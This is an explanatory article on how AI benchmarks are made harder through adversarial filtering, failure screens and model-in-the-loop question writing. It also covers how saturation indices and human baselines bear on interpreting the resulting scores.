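# Making AI benchmarks harder: adversarial filtering, perturbation and what they do to measured progress

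## What is a benchmark score, and why are benchmarks made harder?

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of tasks with known answers and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that AI labs quote coding scores when they promote a new model, and that companies use the same scores to decide which tools to buy. As models improve, the best ones eventually answer nearly everything correctly, and the test no longer shows which of them is better. Its builders then either write a harder test or make the old one harder. Hardening is any change to a benchmark that is meant to lower the scores of current models. It usually does lower them, but it is often difficult to tell whether they fall because the models lack an ability or because of something in the way the builders made the test harder.

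### The parts of a score

An item is one question or task together with its label, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths problems, contains items like this one: "A shop packs pencils in boxes of 12. Mia buys four boxes and gives away nine pencils. How many does she keep?" The label here is 39. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the label, so a model that gets 300 of 400 items right has an accuracy of 75%.

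Interpreting an accuracy score requires two other numbers, the chance level and the ceiling. The chance level is the score that blind guessing would earn, which is 25% on a test with four options per question. A model that knows 47% of the answers on such a test and guesses the rest will score about 60%. The ceiling is the highest score the benchmark allows. In principle this is 100%, but wrong labels lower it. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. Headroom is the difference between the best current score and the ceiling, so a best score of 93% on that test leaves two points of headroom rather than seven.

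The 400 questions matter mainly because they stand for something broader, such as skill at mathematics. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts such abilities with a person's height, which can be measured directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that the benchmark claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and divided each into a phenomenon, a task that stands for it and a metric that scores the task. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the label. They judged GSM8K generally valid as a measure of grade-school maths, but were more guarded about extending that claim to "logical reasoning".

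An artefact is a feature of a benchmark's design that raises or lowers scores independently of the skill being tested. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Artefacts can also lower scores. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed require a specific output format, and a model that solves a problem but breaks the format gets no credit.

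### Saturation and stagnation

People use "saturated" both for benchmarks on which models have reached human level and for those on which scores have stopped rising. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark appears to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. Their definition leaves out human performance, since models can all outperform people and still differ clearly from one another.

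MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects, is a familiar example of a saturated benchmark. Several leading models have scored above 90% on it, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report an MMLU score, though according to the same paper developers may leave out a score for reasons other than saturation, such as cost. Models ranked next to each other on MMLU can be hard to tell apart even when their scores differ. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a public comparison of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with the uncertainty estimates or statistical tests needed to detect this.

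SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software and automatic tests judge the repairs, looks more like a case of stagnation. In September 2024 the scores of its ten best entries spanned 19.2 points. Two years later the top ten spanned 3.6 points, all between 76% and 80%, and Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) found no significant difference within any of the 45 possible pairs (*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*). Yet together the ten solved 91% of the tasks. That figure is somewhat too high, because the tests accept some wrong repairs, but it suggests that the top entries became hard to tell apart well before they ran out of tasks to solve. OpenAI, which had released the benchmark in August 2024, retired it in February 2026.

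The distinction between stagnation and saturation matters because stagnation can end without any change to the benchmark. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in a slide summary of *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as a plateau that ended after a breakthrough in how models were built. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, since nobody knows the true ceiling of most benchmarks. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that some tasks have a real ceiling far below 100% because the right answer depends on taste or on missing context. In that paper's comparison, the maths benchmarks with tightly bunched leaders all had near-perfect top scores, whereas the leaders on most writing benchmarks bunched well below the maximum. If the argument is right, some apparent stagnation is saturation under a lower ceiling.

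### How the saturation index works

To put a number on the bunching, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the error one should expect in that gap. They start from the standard error of a single score, roughly the amount by which the score would vary if the builders had happened to draw other items of the same kind. For a score *s*, written as a fraction, on a benchmark with *n* items:

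SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff ), where n_eff = n^0.5

The errors of the two models combine into the standard error of the difference:

SE_diff = √( s₁(1 − s₁) / n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅) / n_eff )

Dividing the gap by this error gives the normalised range, and the index follows from it:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_diff

S = exp(−R²)

R is near 0 and the index is near 1 when the gap is tiny compared with the error, and the index falls to practically 0 when the gap is several times the error. Index values of at least 0.7 but below 0.9 count as high saturation, and values of 0.9 or more count as very high.

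Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 400-item benchmark and the fifth-best scores 92%. The effective size is the square root of 400, which is 20. The standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.95 × 0.05 / 20 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 20), or about 7.8 points. The gap is 3 points, so R is about 0.39 and the index is about 0.86, which classifies the benchmark as highly saturated.

Five of the study's own cases show the range of results:

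| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 |

The top two rows look similar but describe different situations. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, the five leaders scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. On LiveBench, whose builders refresh the questions regularly to keep them out of training data, the leaders all scored around 79%. The formula uses the best observed score in place of the maximum possible score, so the index measures only how close together the scores are. Distinguishing saturation, where scores are near the maximum, from stagnation, where they are stuck below it, requires looking at the scores themselves.

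The effective size is also somewhat questionable. Sampling theory would put *n* in the formula, not its square root. Akhtar and colleagues shrink it because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full *n* the largest would have hardly any error and would almost never count as saturated. This is a reasonable convention for comparing benchmarks with each other, but it greatly inflates the error on any one of them. With all 400 items counted, the standard error in the worked case drops from 7.8 points to 1.7, and the index drops from 0.86 to about 0.05, in the "low" band. If the leader scores 95%, the fifth model must fall to about 73% before the usual 95% significance test separates them using the shrunken size, but only to about 91.5% using the full size.

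Even the full-size figure is often too cautious, because it treats the two models as if they had sat different tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired comparison, which uses the fact that models tend to find the same questions hard:

SE_paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation )

If the two models' item-by-item scores in the worked case had a correlation of 0.5, the error would shrink again, from 1.7 points to about 1.2, and the 3-point gap would become significant. So a benchmark with a high saturation index can still separate its leaders if someone publishes the item-level results and runs a paired test. Sometimes the leaders really are tied. The SWE-bench Verified result above came from paired tests.

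### What sixty benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks. They drew candidates from highly cited papers and from 61 model reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, then kept those with clear documentation and a usable leaderboard. They added others to fill gaps, for instance in languages other than English. A team of 23 researchers annotated the benchmarks, and Akhtar and colleagues examined how saturation related to 14 properties, including age, number of items, answer format, and who wrote the questions.

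Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those reached 0.9. That is nearly half, but the count depends heavily on the researchers' settings, and the order of the benchmarks is much more reliable. When the researchers put the full number of items into the formula, the order from most to least saturated barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band.

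Older benchmarks were saturated more often, though the difference was smaller than one might expect. Of the benchmarks released within the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend on its own was not statistically significant. In a regression that included all the properties, age and number of items had the most consistent effects. The study's suggested explanation is that developers keep tuning their models against the same fixed target until the differences between models shrink, but it acknowledges that its data do not identify the cause.

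Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the saturation index is calculated using the number of items. The scores of 95% and 92% in the worked example would give an index of 0.48 instead of 0.86 on a benchmark of 10,000 items. More items do still allow finer comparisons, so if the top models are tied because a test is short, its builder can add questions of the same difficulty instead of harder ones.

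Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones. Part of the raw difference arises because crowdsourced benchmarks tend to be older, but expert-written ones were less saturated even at comparable ages, and ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard (a selection of difficult tasks from a larger collection) remained unsaturated after long use. The authors suggest that adversarial design, in which questions target the weaknesses of current models, may also help benchmarks resist saturation. The evidence for this is thin, and their main example, Dynabench, a platform where people keep writing new questions against current models, is not among the 60 benchmarks studied.

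Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that secrecy alone is no lasting defence. This is likely to surprise benchmark builders, because keeping questions secret should prevent familiarity, the advantage a model has on an item because that item, or a close copy, was in its training data. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few for the study to detect even a large benefit from secrecy. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The study also found no meaningful difference between the 28 benchmarks with multiple-choice or similar formats and the 31 that ask for free-form answers, and this comparison is more reliable because both groups are larger.

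### Why builders choose to harden

When a valid benchmark saturates, the leading models may have reached its ceiling because they have mastered the task, which Akhtar and colleagues count as progress. A harder test can then measure more advanced abilities. There is less reason to make a benchmark harder when the leading models are tied because the test is short or its scoring is crude. Dong and colleagues argue that this is common among tests of AI agents, where much of the apparent saturation comes from scoring each attempt only as a pass or a fail.

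Each harder edition of a benchmark also makes new results more difficult to compare with earlier ones. Dong and colleagues reviewed 57 reports on flagship models from seven labs and found that only a third of the agent results in a typical report were comparable with those for the same lab's previous flagship. The rest used a different benchmark, version, subset or test setup.

Builders who go ahead have four ways of doing it, and many benchmarks combine them:

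- **Select.** They run a model on a large pool of items and drop those it finds easy, a method known as adversarial filtering.
- **Write against a model.** People compose new items while a live model answers, and keep the ones it gets wrong.
- **Alter.** They change existing items, for example by swapping the numbers, adding answer options or lengthening the problem.
- **Score more strictly.** They leave the questions alone and ask more of a model before it earns the point, such as a correct answer on every one of several attempts.

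## How does adversarial filtering choose which questions to keep?

Researchers first developed adversarial filtering to deal with wrong answers that were too easy to spot. People who write thousands of wrong options for multiple-choice tests fall into habits, such as keeping them short or reusing the same few words. A model can learn those habits and find the right option without understanding the question. A pattern that leads to the right answer without the skill the benchmark is meant to measure is called a shortcut. The first filters were built to remove shortcuts, but other researchers later used similar procedures simply to make tests harder. It is often unclear whether a filter has removed shortcuts or just made the test harder.

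### From SWAG to HellaSwag

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) presents a test of 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. One question opens with a woman on a stage taking a seat at a piano and offers four possible next sentences. In the right one, she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. In one of the wrong ones, she is in the crowd, watching the dancers. The right ending was usually the video's real next caption. To get the wrong endings, the team had a language model write 1,023 candidates for each opening, then used a filter to pick nine that were hard to tell from a real caption.

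In each round of filtering, the researchers made a new random split of the questions, trained a new classifier on 80% of them to tell real endings from generated ones, and tested it on the other 20%. They replaced generated endings that the classifier easily recognised as fake with others it rated as more realistic. The classifier combined four small models that used only stylistic features, such as an ending's length, word choice and sequence of parts of speech. Over the rounds, its accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance. Crowd workers then read the surviving endings and removed those that were gibberish or fitted the opening as well as the real one.

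At release, five crowd workers voting together got 88% right on a sample of 100 questions, and the best model got 59.2% on the test. Zellers and colleagues warned that their filter checked only style and that subtle artefacts probably remained. Two months later, *BERT* (2018), which introduced Google's language model of that name, reported 86.3%, above the 85.0% scored by a single human expert.

To find out how BERT had done it, *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) hid parts of the questions. When BERT was given only the four endings, without the opening, its accuracy dropped only from 86.7% to 74.8%. When the words within each ending were also shuffled, it still got 60.4%, while guessing would score 25%. BERT could therefore answer most questions without the opening or the word order. It had mainly learned from the training questions to recognise machine-written text, which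 the small stylistic models had been too weak to do.

A stronger filter also needed a newer generator. The researchers reran the filtering with BERT as the classifier, and its accuracy on the original generator's endings never fell below about 75%, because those endings differed too much from human writing. With endings from GPT, a newer generator, it fell below 30%. HellaSwag therefore paired GPT with BERT-Large as the adversary model, whose errors determine what stays in the dataset. It also added longer passages from the how-to website WikiHow. Generated endings had to be long enough for people to notice the nonsense, but longer endings were also easier for BERT to detect. The team settled on two sentences for WikiHow. On the shorter video captions, people also had trouble with the filtered endings and initially got only 60% right. The team replaced the endings that workers found realistic,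 and after several rounds this rose to 94%.

The finished benchmark had 70,000 questions. People scored 95.6% on it, and BERT-Large scored 47.3%. Every other model in the comparison did worse, even though the questions had been filtered against BERT-Large.

HellaSwag's reputation has since declined. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) reports typos, grammatical errors and ambiguous answer options, and finds that for most HellaSwag questions, the question text does not affect which ending a model picks. This looks like the flaw HellaSwag was supposed to fix. Training data could also explain the result, since a model trained on the items might pick the right ending without using the opening. Either way, a good score does not necessarily indicate commonsense reasoning, although the paper says HellaSwag may still be useful to engineers alongside other benchmarks.

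### How AFLite scores an item

SWAG's method needs a machine that can keep producing wrong answers, which many benchmarks don't have. In WinoGrande, for example, crowd workers wrote sentences with a blank that one of two names or nouns in the sentence must fill. For these, *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), which drops some items and leaves the rest unchanged. AFLite also takes much less compute than SWAG's method, because the large adversary model runs only once.

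Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, later gave the method a mathematical justification. Take a set *S* of items, train a simple classifier on a random part of it, and test the classifier on the rest. The expected accuracy, R(*S*), measures how far the items give away one another's answers. The ideal filter would find the set of at least *n* items for which R(*S*) is lowest, but the number of possible sets is astronomically large. However, R(*S*) can be split into contributions from single items:

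R(S) = (1 / |S|) × Σ p(i)

Here |*S*| is the number of items and *p(i)* is the probability that a classifier trained without item *i* predicts its label correctly. Dropping the items with the highest *p(i)* is therefore a natural way to push R(*S*) down. It is only an approximation, because removing items also changes what the next classifiers learn. AFLite proceeds as follows:

1. **Fix the representations.** The builders fine-tune the adversary model on a small share of the items and set that share aside. The model then turns each remaining item into a list of numbers, its embedding, which stays the same from here on.
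2. **Split at random.** They divide the items into a training part and a held-out part.
3. **Train a weak classifier.** A linear classifier, which can only add up weighted numbers, learns to predict labels from the embeddings in the training part. It then predicts the label of every held-out item.
4. **Repeat the split.** They do this many times, with a new split and a new classifier each time. Both papers used 64 splits for their language benchmarks.
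5. **Score each item.** The predictability score, an estimate of *p(i)*, is the number of correct held-out predictions for the item divided by all held-out predictions for it.
6. **Remove.** They drop the items with the highest scores, provided these reach a threshold, up to a fixed number per round. For WinoGrande the threshold was 0.75 and the limit was 500 items.
7. **Start again** from step 2 with the items that are left, until too few reach the threshold or the set reaches its minimum size.

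Suppose an item lands in the held-out part in 60 of the 64 splits, and 54 of those 60 classifiers label it correctly. Its score is 54/60, or 0.90. With a threshold of 0.75, the builders remove it unless more than 500 items score higher in that round, in which case it stays until the next. An item with 42 correct predictions out of 60 scores 0.70 and stays, but its score may change in the next round.

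On WinoGrande, AFLite cut about 47,000 items to 12,282. People scored 94.0% on the remaining items, and the best model, an improved version of BERT called RoBERTa, scored 79.1%. Models had already reached about 90% on a variant of the Winograd Schema Challenge, the small expert-written test on which WinoGrande is modeled. WinoGrande stayed difficult for models longer than SWAG did. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023, still below the human score.

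Sakaguchi and colleagues also checked whether AFLite did more than shrink the dataset. They measured how far the embeddings of items with one label were from those of items with the other, using a statistic that is 0 when the two groups overlap completely. The statistic was 2.53 before filtering, 2.51 after removing items at random, 2.42 after removing items whose individual words were clues to the answer, and 0.12 after AFLite. The large drop is not surprising, since AFLite removes the items whose labels a classifier can predict from the embeddings.

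### What filtering did to SNLI

Le Bras and colleagues also tested the method on SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They used AFLite with RoBERTa as the adversary to cut the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000, and filtered the test items in the same way. The table gives accuracy in percent. The middle column shows results from training on 92,000 randomly chosen pairs, to control for the loss of training data.

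| | Full SNLI | Random 92,000 | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa, second sentence only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

After filtering, RoBERTa went from scoring 4.5 points above people to scoring 15 points below them. Repeating the filtering accounts for part of the drop. When the researchers removed the same number of pairs in one pass with one model, RoBERTa scored 72.1%. They took this as support for the full procedure, but it shows only that repeated filtering makes the set harder, not that it removes more shortcuts.

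The third row of the table is better evidence. The label describes how two sentences relate, so the second sentence alone should not be enough to predict it, yet RoBERTa scored 72.0% with only that sentence. Filtering cut this to 48.5%. Guessing among three labels would score about 33%, so some of the shortcut may remain. The filtered set also contains more pairs in which the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, and a model that predicts this label often would score higher as a result.

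The researchers also tested AFLite on artificial data in which they had planted a shortcut. They arranged points in concentric rings, so that no straight line could separate the two classes, and gave three-quarters of the points extra features that revealed their class. With the widest gaps between the rings, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 83.5% before filtering to 50.7% afterwards, about the same as guessing. A more flexible classifier, which could learn the rings themselves, fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. With the narrowest gaps, it fell from 83.8% to 70.7%. The flexible classifier had also been using the planted features, so it is hard to say how much of that drop came from losing them and how much from losing points it had classified by position.

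A further test used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose models that rely on shared words. In the pairs the researchers used, the second sentence resembles the first but does not follow from it. They compared RoBERTa trained on 182,000 filtered SNLI pairs with RoBERTa trained on all 550,000. The model trained on the filtered pairs scored higher in all three categories of HANS: 94.1% against 88.4%, 46.3% against 28.2%, and 38.5% against 21.7%. The two models scored about the same on most of the other outside tests. Training on the removed pairs had therefore apparently made the model rely more on superficial resemblance. However, this result concerns training data and is weaker evidence about whether the filtered pairs make a fair test.

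The human scores suggest that AFLite didn't remove only pairs with shortcuts. People presumably answer SNLI by reading both sentences, so their accuracy should have stayed about the same if only those pairs had been removed. It fell by 10.3 points, a third of RoBERTa's fall. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also remove pairs that are genuinely easy. In one removed pair, the first sentence describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand, and the second is "A man smiles."

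### Failure screens

A failure screen is a simpler filter. Benchmark builders run one or more trained models on a pool of questions and keep only the questions the models get wrong. They don't train a classifier on the pool, so whether a question is kept doesn't depend on patterns in the other questions.

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used such a screen to build ImageNet-A, a harder test for models that name the object in a photograph. ImageNet, the standard dataset for this task, has 1,000 classes of object. The team chose 200 of them and downloaded new photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on ten crops of each photograph. They threw out a photograph if any crop produced the right answer or if either version gave the true class more than 15% confidence. They then limited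 each kind of mistake, such as labelling a Persian cat as a lynx, to 15 photographs, and picked clear pictures of a single class by hand.

The filtering removed almost all the candidate photographs. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after screening by the classifiers and 1,452 after the limit on repeated mistakes, and the researchers picked 80 of those. The whole benchmark has 7,500 photographs. The researchers estimate that people get about 90% of them right. DenseNet-121, a classifier that wasn't used in the screening, gets about 2%. Hendrycks and colleagues note that their filter was more extreme than those used on language benchmarks, because it kept only the hardest items, while the others removed the easiest and kept those of middling difficulty.

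Some of that difficulty came from how the pictures were framed. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, found that enlarging each picture and cropping it to the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58%. To account for zooming in their own benchmark, they tested CLIP ViT-L/14, an image model from OpenAI, on 324 views of every picture in seven existing datasets, combining 36 levels of zoom with nine positions. ImageNet-Hard contains only pictures that CLIP got wrong in every view. Classifiers that work at the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels score below 19% on it.

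How much a screen removes depends on how many models and attempts it involves. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran several screens on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Screening with a single ResNet-50 left about a quarter of them, requiring four models to fail left 10.8%, and ImageNet-Hard's rule left 3.3%. The stricter the screen, the larger the share of remaining images with wrong labels.

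Builders of current benchmarks often use milder rules. ARCH-B, by Parikh and García del Castillo y López (2026), tests whether a model can recognise the same building in photographs, floor plans and other drawings. A program generated 2,200 four-option questions from a collection of 3.9 million images. The researchers ran four models on them: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pixtral Large and GPT-4.1. They kept the 1,013 questions that at most two of the four answered correctly. Two reviewers then went through these and selected 354. The numbers at each stage were:

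| Screening models correct | Questions after screening | Questions in ARCH-B | Accuracy of other models on these (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 147 | 33 | 28.65 |
| One | 256 | 77 | 41.38 |
| Two | 610 | 244 | 59.02 |

The last column suggests that the screen found real differences in difficulty, since questions that more of the four screening models got wrong were also missed by more of the models that had no part in the screening. The "at most two" rule also has an advantage on a four-option test. If all four models guess, at least one will choose the right answer 68% of the time, so a rule that requires every model to fail would discard most of the questions that no model can answer. The "at most two" rule keeps about 95% of them.

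A screen based on one attempt also keeps some questions that a model would normally get right, because a model's answer to a difficult question can change from one attempt to the next. During screening, the four models together gave 565 correct answers to the 354 questions that ended up in ARCH-B. On the finished benchmark, three of the four gave 645 correct answers, with GPT-4.1 scoring 78%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71% and Pixtral Large 33%. Differences in prompts or image handling may explain part of the increase.

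ARCH-B also lacks a safeguard that the older benchmarks had. High human scores on SWAG, WinoGrande and ImageNet-A showed that the items left after filtering were answerable. On ARCH-B, paid volunteers averaged 35.35% over 583 sessions, below most of the models. The volunteers were not architects, and their pay did not depend on accuracy, so their low average does not mean that the questions are faulty. But without high human scores, the evidence that the questions are fair comes from the two reviewers, who had to agree that each one had a single correct answer that a person could find.

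### Shortcuts and easy items

Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted to remove items that a model can answer without common sense. Parikh and García del Castillo y López mainly wanted to remove items that were too easy. Both procedures discard items that a model answers correctly, but a correct answer does not show how the model reached it. The following three invented four-option items show the problem. The last column gives the accuracy of a model that sees only the options.

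| Item | Predictability score | Result at a threshold of 0.75 | Accuracy with the question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How many pencils are in two boxes of 12?" | 0.95 | Removed | 0.25 |
| A hard chemistry question whose right option is by far the longest | 0.95 | Removed | 0.95 |
| A hard chemistry question with four similar options | 0.40 | Kept | 0.25 |

The first item is a fair test of simple arithmetic, but the second tests almost nothing, because a model can get it right by always picking the longest option. AFLite removes both because it uses only their predictability scores, which are the same. A failure screen would also remove both if its models answered them correctly.

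The size of the drop in a score also does not show whether the removed questions contained shortcuts. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a filter removes 70 of those 90. The model's score falls from 90% to 67%, or 20 out of 30, whether all 70 questions contained shortcuts or none did. If all of them did, the original 90% greatly overstated the model's skill, but if none did, the 90% was accurate and the filter only replaced a broad test with a selection of its harder questions. Whether that selection still measures the intended skill is a separate problem.

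AFLite's classifiers are so simple that, in principle, they can learn only simple patterns, which should make the method favour shortcuts. But they work on embeddings from a large model already trained on the task, and that model may have largely worked out the answers. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied a version of AFLite to the evaluation sets of four language benchmarks, with 18 different adversary models. In most cases the first round removed more than half the items, and stronger adversaries tended to remove more. One would expect this if the classifiers were largely recovering answers that a competent model had already worked out. The surviving items were disproportionately ones on which human annotators disagreed, and the ranking of models changed with the choice of adversary.

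When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on the 9,248 WinoGrande training items that survived AFLite's filtering, it did no better than chance on the benchmark. When they trained it on 10,234 randomly selected items, most of which AFLite had removed, it scored 74.7%. If the removed items had taught the model only shortcuts that no longer worked, they should not have helped it on the filtered benchmark. Many of them were probably ordinary, easy examples of the skill being tested, although they may also have taught shortcuts that the filter missed.

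Some artefacts are likely to survive filtering, because a filter finds only the patterns that its own classifiers can detect. The stylistic models used to filter SWAG missed patterns that BERT later exploited. *Back to Square One* (2021) similarly points out that AFLite removed the WinoGrande items that were easy for linear classifiers, but that it is unclear how free of artefacts the remaining items are.

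To tell a shortcut from an easy item, builders need information that the filter does not use. Hiding part of the question, as in the last column of the table above, is the most direct way to get it, and it exposed the faults of both SWAG and SNLI. But it works only when the shortcut is in the part left visible. For example, AFLite removed a WinoGrande sentence about a monkey who loves playing with balls and ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting. Sakaguchi and colleagues regard this as a shortcut because a model can match the positive word "exciting" with the thing the monkey loves. The clue runs through the whole sentence, so hiding half would remove it too. A person who knows that monkeys play with what excites them would use the same words to reach the same answer.

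## What happens when people write questions to defeat a model?

A filter can only choose among existing questions. In model-in-the-loop collection, people write new ones against a live model. The writer sees each answer at once and can reword the question or try another idea until the model fails. Ideally this reveals weaknesses that nobody had thought to test for, but writers may instead learn the oddities of one model.

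### How a round of writing works

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, ran three rounds of this on the same three-label task as SNLI, but with a longer passage in place of the first sentence. Each round had five steps:

1. A crowd worker receives a short passage and a target label, such as "contradicts", and writes a sentence that fits the label.
2. The adversary model labels the pair, and the worker sees how much probability it gave to each label.
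3. If the model picks the target label, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. If it picks another label, the worker explains why it might have failed.
4. Two other people check the pair. If they disagree, a third breaks the tie, and the team discards pairs that remain in dispute.
5. The team trains a new model on the collected pairs and older data. This model is the adversary in the next round.

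In one case, the passage defined melee weapons as those used in hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. A worker wrote that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. This contradicts the passage, but the model labeled the sentence as following from it. Two checkers agreed with the worker, and one thought the sentence neither followed from the passage nor contradicted it. Workers earned a bonus only for sentences that fooled the model and passed the check.

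In the first round, the model workers tried to fool was BERT-Large. For the second and third rounds, the team trained several copies of RoBERTa, a stronger model, and picked one at random for each attempt so that workers could not exploit the flaws of a single copy. The last two columns give the accuracy of a RoBERTa trained on all three rounds and on older data, first when given the whole pair and then with the passage hidden.

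| Round | Pairs collected | Attempts that were confirmed model errors (%) | Average tries per passage | Accuracy, full pair (%) | Accuracy, passage hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,000 | 18.3 | 3.4 | 73.8 | 49.7 |
| 2 | 47,000 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 48.9 | 46.3 |
| 3 | 103,000 | 8.6 | 6.4 | 44.4 | 42.8 |

The same model scored 92.6% on SNLI. The third round also used new kinds of passage, such as news and fiction. On Wikipedia passages alone, the error rate fell again, to 6.9%.

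The last column is a reason to interpret these scores cautiously. In rounds 2 and 3, RoBERTa scored less than three points higher with the passage than without it. Guessing would score 33%, so most of RoBERTa's advantage over guessing may have come from habits in how the workers wrote, such as using more negation in contradictions. Nie and colleagues concluded that the test pairs were too hard for the models of the time. They may be right, but then small improvements on these rounds did not necessarily reflect better reasoning.

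The writers also made mistakes. In the first round the model disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of attempts, but the checkers confirmed an error on only 18.3%, leaving about 38% of the apparent failures unconfirmed. In the second and third rounds, about 51% were unconfirmed. As a model improves, it makes fewer real errors, but people keep writing faulty questions at much the same rate. Faulty questions then account for a growing share of the apparent failures, which makes the checking in step 4 more important. The checking seems to have worked reasonably well here, since an expert who reviewed 500 development pairs from each round found only 3% to 4% ambiguous or debatable.

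### What a stronger adversary changes

Nie and colleagues changed the model, the training data and some of the passages between rounds, so it is hard to tell what each change did. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) kept the task fixed and changed only the model that writers tried to beat. Their dataset, AdversarialQA, consists of questions about Wikipedia passages. The writer highlights the answer in the passage, and the model wins if its answer shares enough words with the highlighted one. Writers produced 12,000 questions against each of three models: BiDAF (an older design), then BERT, then RoBERTa. The whole project cost about $27,000, or 75 cents per question.

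Three other people then tried to answer each development and test question, and the team dropped the question if none of them gave the writer's answer. The last two columns below give scores on the remaining test questions, based on word overlap with the writer's answer. "Best model" means the better of BERT and RoBERTa after training on all the collected data and on SQuAD, the ordinary dataset that supplied the passages.

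| Adversary | Writers beat it (%) | Questions judged answerable (%) | People's score | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4 | 88.0 | 78.5 | 74.1 |
| BERT | 47.1 | 85.4 | 76.9 | 65.1 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0 | 82.6 | 73.7 | 54.2 |

Stronger adversaries led writers to produce questions that were harder for people and much harder for models. The gap between human and model scores grew from about 4 points to about 20. The first row also shows how quickly newer models can catch up on such a benchmark. BiDAF answered none of those questions correctly, but newer models were close to human level on them by the time the dataset came out.

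### Dynabench and the idea of a test that never ends

Both datasets became the starting point for Dynabench (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a website where anyone could try to fool a current model and where new rounds would begin as models improved. Its first four tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from a text, answering questions about a passage, recognising positive and negative opinions, and detecting hate speech. Together they had about 268,000 examples by early 2021.

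For the hate speech task, the team hired and trained analysts because crowd workers were unlikely to handle such subtle material. The team ran four rounds, retraining the model after each, and the final model scored 94% on an outside set of diagnostic tests. For the opinion task, the team compared workers who wrote from scratch with workers who edited a sentence from a real review, and found that editing produced more varied language. Checkers confirmed model errors on 35% of the examples in this task, which some researchers had regarded as solved.

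Kiela and colleagues reported that a checked example in Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for SNLI, and they expected the price to rise as models became harder to fool. They thought experts would eventually have to replace untrained workers. They also acknowledged that question writers cannot test their questions against future models, and recommended testing new models on every past round so that old weaknesses could not return unnoticed.

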